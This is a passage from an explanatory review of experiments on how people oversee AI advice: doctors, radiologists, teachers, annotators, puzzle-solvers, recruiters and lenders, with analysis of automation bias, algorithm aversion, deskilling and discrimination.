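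Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, hospitals would do best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

### Wrong answers from language models

A language model gives doctors a fluent argument along with its answer, which could make a mistake harder to spot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described their plan for a randomised trial of this risk with ChatGPT-4o in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model's advice. One group received the model's normal advice. For the other group, the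 researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

The doctors with normal advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with altered advice scored 73.3%. If the altered advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it appeared, it lowered them by about 23 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Some doctors gave up a diagnosis they would have reached alone, which is automation bias. Others would have been wrong without AI too, and only missed out on correct advice. To separate the two effects, a trial would have to record each doctor's answer before showing the advice.

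In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the doctors saw an answer from CORA, a system that lets a language model search medical texts and cite them. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

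The citations strongly affected whom the doctors believed. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 if they saw no support. Relying on the citations was sensible in general, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support for its answer and 66% of the time when they did not. But the citations were not assigned at random, and questions with a convincing but misleading source may be harder, so the citations may not fully explain why doctors gave up correct answers.

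In this experiment, rejecting good advice did more harm than accepting bad advice. In 61 cases, a doctor who started with a wrong answer did not accept CORA's correct one. In 17 cases, a doctor gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, which is better than the doctors managed with its help. Treated as overseers of CORA, the doctors had a catch rate of 0.34 and a false-override rate of 0.10. The ratio between these rates is 3.2, but with a system this accurate it would have had to be 7 for the doctors to break even.

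*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. Their median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two later trials in which AI did help. In one, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer to make them. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

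All of these trials used written cases or exam questions, which give a language model everything it needs in text. On a ward, the doctor has to find out which facts matter, and can see and question the patient. The trials therefore probably understate what a doctor adds.

### Warnings about AI error

The simplest precaution is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with students and online volunteers, who were not recruited as clinicians. The participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. All except one group in the third experiment, which worked without AI throughout, received advice from a simulated AI on 60 samples. The advice was wrong on ten, all of the same type, in which the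 colours split 60 to 40 in a particular direction. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

| Errors on the type of sample the AI always got wrong | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Told that 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2:** general warning | 17% | 14% |
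| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3:** general warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the advice was wrong made the fewest errors. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI system's errors than its accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, because the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group told nothing, in the second half of the AI phase.

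The general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes worked well in the second experiment but barely helped in the third while the AI was on. Both groups with AI made many more errors on these samples than people who worked alone, who almost never got them wrong.

When the AI was off, people who had worked with it still tended to repeat its mistake. They had learned a wrong rule, which is different from losing skill. In the third experiment, the unwarned group made significantly more of these errors than the group that had never used AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the warning protected people.

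Knowing the error rate was not enough to avoid the errors. In the first experiment, the group told nothing about accuracy estimated that 22% of the advice was wrong, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate, but it still made the most mistakes. The information about accuracy helped people catch more of the AI's errors without making them noticeably more likely to reject correct advice, as a good warning should. This is much easier when anyone can check the advice by looking at the colours. A doctor who becomes suspicious of an AI reading of a mammogram may have no check that simple.

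### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Besides using warnings to change how carefully doctors read each case, a hospital can use AI to decide where careful reading is most needed. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two procedures to test whether the second reader is always necessary.

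In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on the higher-risk mammograms the software also marked suspicious areas. No woman received a result from the software alone. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

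Gommers and colleagues reported the final outcomes in *The Lancet* in 2026, after two years of follow-up. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | AI group | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
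| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The danger was that a single radiologist who saw a low score would relax and miss a cancer, an omission error that no second reader could correct. A large effect should have produced more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had 11 fewer, a difference too small to show that AI reduced them. The uncertainty range, from 35% fewer to 18% more, met the trial's standard for being no worse than two readers.

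The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cases, because some tumours grow quickly after a mammogram that was correctly read as clear. Some detected cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not purely a benefit. Because the trial tested the whole procedure at once, it cannot show how much the marks on the images, the radiologists' extra care with high scores and the allocation of second readings each contributed to the gain.

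Overseeing the AI was much less demanding for radiologists in MASAI than in the laboratory studies. The score showed them where to spend effort, and they still read every image themselves. They did not have to decide in every case whether a finished AI diagnosis was right. Agarwal and colleagues proposed a different solution, handing some cases over to the AI entirely.

### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

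MASAI did not test how well the radiologists would read if the software became unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined that question for colonoscopy in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it for only some examinations, depending on the date.

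The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The fall of six percentage points persisted when the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result cannot come from beginners who had never learned to work without help.

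Such a fall would be expected if skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge argued, but this study cannot establish that the doctors' skills faded. It observed the same centres at two times and had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have lowered the rate. Detection with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. Either the software was of little use, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or something else was making the doctors less thorough.

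A heavier workload is one possible explanation. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. A doctor with more patients to see may withdraw the camera faster and miss more without having lost any skill. Doctors may also have paid less attention on days without AI because they had grown used to the software's prompts, and a reminder might reverse that. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times, but a change in habits or workload could take effect much sooner.

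## Teachers, annotators and puzzle solvers given wrong machine answers

When a doctor accepts a machine's wrong suggestion, the reason is often unclear. The doctor may think the machine is more competent, or may want to avoid the work of disagreeing. Several recent experiments outside medicine try to separate such causes. The researchers plant the errors, so they know which answers are wrong, and then change one condition at a time.

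### The same mark from a colleague or a machine

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how believing that a mark came from a machine affects teachers' own marking. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had answered four of five questions correctly and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had answered only one correctly and deserved 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could find the fair mark by counting before they entered their own.

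The researchers calculated a "grading fairness gap" for each teacher:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|.$$

A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

| Version | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
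| Lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers changed harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI system. The researchers report an adjusted difference of 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap under the human label. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The researchers detected no effect of the label for lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. This result alone therefore does not show that teachers treated lenient AI and human marks alike. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

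The label mattered less than one might expect from the 22%. Teachers removed only about half of the three-point error on average, whoever had supposedly given the harsh mark, even with the correct answers marked for them. They may have anchored on the 5 or thought 8 was too generous. The experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a 5, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

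### Which teachers deferred, and why

The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). The researchers found no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers or those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning", because the groups with a significant effect are those one might expect to be most capable of checking an AI system. But finding a significant effect in one group and not in another does not establish that the groups differ. Some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap, including those for younger and older teachers, and Goulas and colleagues advise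 caution.

Megalokonomou attributes the asymmetry to people interpreting strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. After entering their mark, teachers rated the ability, fairness and other qualities of whoever had given the original one. In a statistical analysis of harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares total more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately and the two perceptions overlap.

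A teacher who has just left a mark nearly unchanged has a reason to call the marker competent, so the decision may have caused the rating. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both versions, yet they explain the harsh result by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability. These claims seem to contradict each other. The experiment shows that the label changed teachers' marks but doesn't establish why.

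The teachers deferred to the AI even though they were not, on average, enthusiastic about AI marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.33.

### The cost of correcting a wrong figure

An overseer can often accept an output with one click but has to do extra work to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work makes people more likely to accept errors. They paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from greenhouse gas emissions tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

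Each participant checked ten tables, seven of which counted towards the results. In those seven, four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Participants who had to type a replacement caught fewer wrong figures, as one would expect if people avoid work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

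The lower catch rate should therefore be weighed against any fall in needless corrections. If overall accuracy stayed the same, the false-override rate must have fallen by about a third more than the catch rate, because there were only three correct figures for every four wrong ones. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same changes in the two rates would improve accuracy, because there are nine correct outputs for each wrong one. The typing requirement would then do more harm than good only if a missed error did more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless correction. Missed errors are that harmful in some fields, and employers there should be wary of making corrections laborious.

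The typing requirement may also work as a check, because someone who suspects an error and looks for the right figure may discover that the original was right. The experiment cannot separate this benefit from the deterrent effect of extra work. Adding a task of equal length that gives no information about the table could separate the two.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections. The people judging would then have no reason to accept a figure just to save effort. This would probably increase both the catch rate and the false-override rate, as in the half of the experiment without typing, so it suits work where missed errors are particularly harmful.

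### Attitudes to AI and knowledge of the task

Beck and colleagues had also surveyed some of the participants, only 1,230 of them, about AI a week earlier. People with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is consistent with the idea that believing a machine is competent makes people defer to it, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

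The researchers tried to change people's beliefs about this particular system by making its first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. Three examples may be too few to change an opinion, or people may have judged each table on its merits.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. When a correct figure from BlackBerry's report seemed to break those rules, only 21% accepted it. Many participants apparently lacked the knowledge to judge the harder tables, and being more suspicious would not have given them that knowledge.

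This may also explain why offering a bonus had no meaningful effect. Half the participants could win £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Participants may also have been trying their best already, in which case a larger bonus would not have helped, because it would not have taught them the reporting rules.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

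Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School used puzzles that most adults can solve if they think carefully. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven such puzzles and, in most conditions, an AI assistant they could consult. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

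Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They regard it as broader than automation bias, because a person who surrenders stops deliberating altogether. But they infer surrender from the answers people gave, so they cannot distinguish someone who copied the answer without thinking from someone who read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing.

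The 79.8% figure also overstates the harm, because the wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. People without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right, about 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less. If wrong advice affected only the people who consulted the assistant, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, so most of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have failed the puzzle without help.

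Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. An overseer who feels sure has less reason to check again or ask a colleague.

### A thirty-second limit

In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the assistant, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it did not make people consult the assistant more often, and those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

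The time limit seems to have reduced people's ability to find the right answer more than their willingness to reject a wrong one. Across Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, when people under the time limit consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they reached the right answer only 6.2% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 13.8% of the time. Some of the failures may be people who ran out of time, which the researchers counted as an incorrect answer. An overseer who must supply a replacement answer can therefore notice an error and still fail to correct it.

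### Bonuses with and without feedback

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested motivation with 450 people. One group earned $0.20 and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
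| Right answers rejected, when consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Combining bonuses with feedback led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. However, it also made them much better at solving puzzles alone, which by itself would help them recognise wrong advice. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with bonuses and feedback and by about 12 in the other group, which was less accurate to begin with and so had less to lose.

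The experiment gave bonuses and feedback to the same people, so it cannot show which of the two helped. Feedback can encourage people to try harder, but it can also reveal that an assistant is unreliable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) varied the money separately. The questions were about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The AI answers were nearly always wrong. In the conditions with money, participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one.

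In the experiment that reminded people of the payment before each question, payment reduced the average number of requests for AI advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. Accuracy among people with access to AI rose from 11% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right under the same payments. Payment therefore slightly reduced reliance on bad advice, but much of the harm remained. Accountability, another way to motivate people, also had mixed results in the flight simulator experiments, where it helped students more than pilots.

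Marcoccia and colleagues also found that access to AI made people much less likely to admit that they did not know. Without money at stake, people declined 32% of the questions when they had no AI and 2% when they did. With money at stake, the figures were 41% and 8%. The effect was much the same whether people requested the AI's answer or it appeared automatically. An employer may expect overseers to pass doubtful cases to a specialist, but an overseer who no longer feels doubt will not refer them.

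### What planted errors leave out

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than most employers would tolerate. About half of the assistant's answers in the puzzle experiments were wrong, and so were four of the seven scored suggestions in the emissions task. As in the medical experiments, such frequent errors make relying on AI look more harmful than it would be with a better system. The results of the first puzzle experiment suggest that people would solve as many puzzles with the assistant as without it if it were right only about 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, and more of their failures would come from not using good advice than from following bad advice.

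Those estimates assume that people would respond to each answer in the same way however often the assistant was right. In daily work they probably would not. Complacency, for example, may develop over hundreds of correct outputs, and experiments with seven puzzles or ten tables are too short to show it. The effort of typing a correction may also matter more at the end of a shift than in a short online task. Feedback at work is rarely as fast and reliable as in the third puzzle experiment, since many employers learn of an error months later or never.

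Planted errors can also be easier to recognise than real ones. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test in which leading AI models marked hundreds of undergraduate essays. They matched the human degree class only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. To correct such a mark, a teacher has to recognise an excellent essay without a list of right and wrong answers. Goulas and colleagues used such a list to isolate the effect of the label, and they note that ambiguity and fatigue could make real teachers either more deferential or more independent. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), they registered a further experiment on whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI marks from bad ones.

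Some of the Greek teachers wrote that when they grade, they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, which the experiment left out. Knowing about these gives a teacher good reasons to change a mark that is correct on paper, but makes it harder for others to tell a justified override from favouritism. The experiments also had no real student who could complain about a mark and no manager who could object to a correction. They measured the effort of disagreeing in seconds of typing, whereas an employee may also have to consider how disagreeing will affect a working relationship.

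## Recruiters and lenders choosing between applicants

Recruiters and loan officers choose between people, so their mistakes can be discriminatory. If a computer system grades women lower than equally qualified men, a careful overseer can correct for it, but an overseer who prefers men can override a fair grade. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a large experiment on how professionals respond to fair and discriminatory systems.

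### Real applicants and two grading systems

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did two tasks. In the first, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, averaging 61. In the second, they received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300 and decided how much, if anything, to return to the lender. On average they returned 108.

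The researchers used these results to train AI systems to predict how well an applicant would do. For each task, a "generic" system used the applicant's age, education, income, gender and nationality, along with an "interview score" from a short questionnaire. A "fair" system left out gender and nationality. Both generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The overseers were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the same two countries. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The system gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

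Recruiters' and lenders' earnings depended on whom they chose. A recruiter earned four points for every sum a chosen applicant had done correctly, minus a wage of 100 points, and a lender earned whatever the chosen borrower had returned. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

### Advice that most participants ignored

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one.

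| Average result | Lenders: points repaid | Recruiters: sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Chosen with generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Participants earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. With the generic system, doing so would have been worth about €0.84 to a recruiter and €0.43 to a lender. These sums are small, so participants had little financial reason to find out whether the advice was good.

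Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. This doesn't show that they are bad at their jobs, because recruiters rarely hire people to add up small numbers, and real borrowers face consequences if they keep the money.

A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants did reject advice that would have improved their results, but they could not have known this, because they saw no record of the AI's accuracy and got no feedback on their choices. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a colleague, so it cannot rule out that participants preferred their own judgement to anybody else's.

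The AI's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The systems learned from the results of the same 528 people whom the professionals later chose between, and were not tested on a separate group. The researchers acknowledge that this could overstate how well the systems would work with new applicants.

### How weak advice can still discriminate

A recruiter choosing between two applicants can agree with the AI 55% of the time while following it in only 10% of choices. If the recruiter ignores the AI in the other 90%, they will still pick the same applicant by chance about half the time, which adds 45 percentage points to the agreement rate.

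This small influence can still change who gets the job. Imagine 1,000 pairs, each with a man and a woman. The recruiter alone would choose the woman in 520 of them, while the AI recommends the woman in only 100. If the recruiter follows the AI in a random tenth of the pairs, the expected number of women chosen is

$$0.9 \times 520 + 0.1 \times 100 = 478.$$

A slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men, although the recruiter ignored the AI 90% of the time. The recruiter's inconsistencies tend to cancel out over many pairs of applicants, but the AI's influence is nearly always in the same direction.

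The same calculation explains why earnings barely changed. A recruiter who followed the generic AI in one pair in ten would gain only a tenth of its advantage, or about half a sum per applicant. That gain is too small to detect among the ordinary differences between participants.

In the experiment, professionals without AI favoured women and Germans overall, although lenders showed no such preference. The fair AI removed the preference for women. According to the conference paper, the generic AI replaced it with a preference for men and led participants to choose fewer Italians. The full report's summary also describes a new bias against women, but its detailed analysis describes a reduced bias against men, with a reversal among male professionals. The generic AI therefore seems to have moved choices towards men, but it may not have left women at a disadvantage overall.

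Participants could hardly have noticed such a shift, since in the imagined example the AI's influence amounts to half a choice over 12 pairs. They also rated the generic and fair systems as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one they had. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. To find out whether oversight is preventing discrimination, an employer therefore has to compare outcomes across many decisions rather than ask the overseers.

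### Personal preferences and selective adherence

Before they saw any applicants, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These stated preferences helped predict whom they chose, with or without AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. This pattern could occur even if nobody paid attention to the AI, so it is not enough to show selective adherence. If the AI recommends a German applicant, a recruiter who prefers Germans will agree with it more often than one who prefers Italians, even if neither has looked at the grade. Selective adherence requires that the recommendation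 change the first recruiter's choices more than the second's.

The experiment provides little evidence of that. Participants' preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. The effects of preferences and advice seem mostly to have added together. A possible exception is that the generic AI moved male professionals towards male applicants more than it moved female professionals.

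This result also counts against a less obvious danger, raised by Khan in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (2023), that accurate information can help a prejudiced person discriminate more consistently. Gaudeul and colleagues give the example of an employer who will hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man. Suppose her true quality is 7 and his is 6. An accurate, unbiased AI reports these figures, so the employer hires the man. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. If this had happened in the experiment, participants' preferences should have had more influence with AI than without it, but they did not.

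Researchers have tested selective adherence more directly among public officials. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just Like I Thought'*, found that police officers were more willing to follow AI recommendations that matched their professional judgement. An officer with good independent evidence has reason to be surer when the AI agrees, so this need not be prejudice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence, where people are more likely to follow advice that matches stereotypes about social groups. They found it among members of the Dutch public, but not when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made them unusually careful. The evidence for selective adherence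 among professionals is therefore mixed.

### Company interests and missing guidance

The JRC experiment rewarded participants for good results but gave them no manager to answer to. The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals about how they make such decisions at work, and some of them also joined group discussions. All were volunteers, so their views may not be typical.

The participants generally saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it reflected company strategy. One German participant from the financial sector asked whether the decision should serve the candidate or the bank, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination by AI systems.

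In the experiment, applicants recommended by the generic AI repaid 4.9 more points, or completed 3.6 more sums, than those recommended by the fair AI. An employer who judged staff only by such results would reward them for following the generic AI, which discriminated, so staff could follow it without being prejudiced themselves.

Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. One described an arrangement in which an AI system calculates a loan's risk and staff may depart from its recommendation if they can justify it, for example after speaking to the customer. That rule doesn't specify which reasons are good enough. Staff members' impressions of a customer's credibility may reflect information the system lacks or a preference for people like themselves.

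Feedback could help distinguish between them. Participants from finance suggested checking past recommendations against how the loans turned out, and said good results would increase their trust. Feedback might also correct their confidence in their own judgement. They generally believed they could weigh how characteristics affect one another, while the AI merely added up separate scores. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the study's simplified display of the grades encouraged this belief, and that the opposite may be true.

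The JRC meant the study to help implement the EU's legal requirement for human oversight. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends guidelines on overriding the system and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would show them patterns that no individual can see in a dozen choices. But the experiment tested neither measure, and feedback that covered only profits could strengthen the incentive to discriminate.

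### Racial preferences in résumé screening

People followed a biased AI much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 online participants to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two of the men were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four had similar qualifications, but the fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any trial in which someone chose him.

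Participants first screened résumés without AI, then three times with simulated AI recommendations. One set was neutral and the other two favoured certain racial groups. The researchers based the moderate bias towards White candidates on the rates at which real language models had preferred them in a simulation, and reversed these rates to create a moderate bias the other way. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

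The table compares how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates, which means choosing two White candidates and one other. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| AI's preference | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
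| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate, towards other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, towards other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, the participants' preferences did not differ significantly from the AI's. Under severe bias, participants resisted slightly, but in 85% to 91% of cases they still favoured the same group as the AI.

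Once the unqualified man was excluded, participants were choosing which one of the four remaining candidates to leave out, so these figures do not mean that 90% of the people chosen were White. If 90% of participants leave out a non-White candidate, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each non-White candidate a 55% chance, compared with 75% for each without any racial preference. That is still a very large disadvantage for someone with equal qualifications.

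Having a low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence. Among participants who said its recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average when it matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may more easily recognise bias that follows familiar stereotypes. The analysis was exploratory, so this explanation needs a separate test.

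### A bias test before the task

About half of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. If someone sorts faster when White people and high status share a key than when Black people and high status do, the test records an association between White people and high status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

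Participants who took the test first tended to make choices that were less in line with racial stereotypes. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher. For Asian candidates, the main change was that preference for them in low-status jobs fell by a similar amount.

The evidence for a benefit is weak. Task order had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant. The effect also covered choices made without AI, so it does not show that the test specifically helped people resist AI recommendations. People's test scores did not help to predict their choices. If the test did work, it may have done so simply by making people think about race just before they chose.

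### Why one group followed and the other did not

The JRC's professionals followed strong recommendations only slightly more often than chance, while Wilson's participants largely reproduced the AI's preferences. The JRC's warning about discrimination probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants with the fair AI received an assurance instead and ignored its advice just as often as those who were warned.

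Professional experience is a more plausible explanation, since people who choose applicants for a living may trust their own judgement more. In Wilson's experiment, however, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference to how people responded to the AI. Most of the participants had little or no such experience, so full-time recruiters may still respond differently.

The similarity of the candidates probably mattered more. Wilson and colleagues matched the four qualified résumés, so participants could let a recommendation decide between them and lose very little. The JRC's applicants differed visibly in income, education and other characteristics. The professionals had also just stated which of these characteristics they preferred, and the researchers had shown them their answers. This may have encouraged them to stick to their preferences, even though doing so did not help them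 find better applicants.

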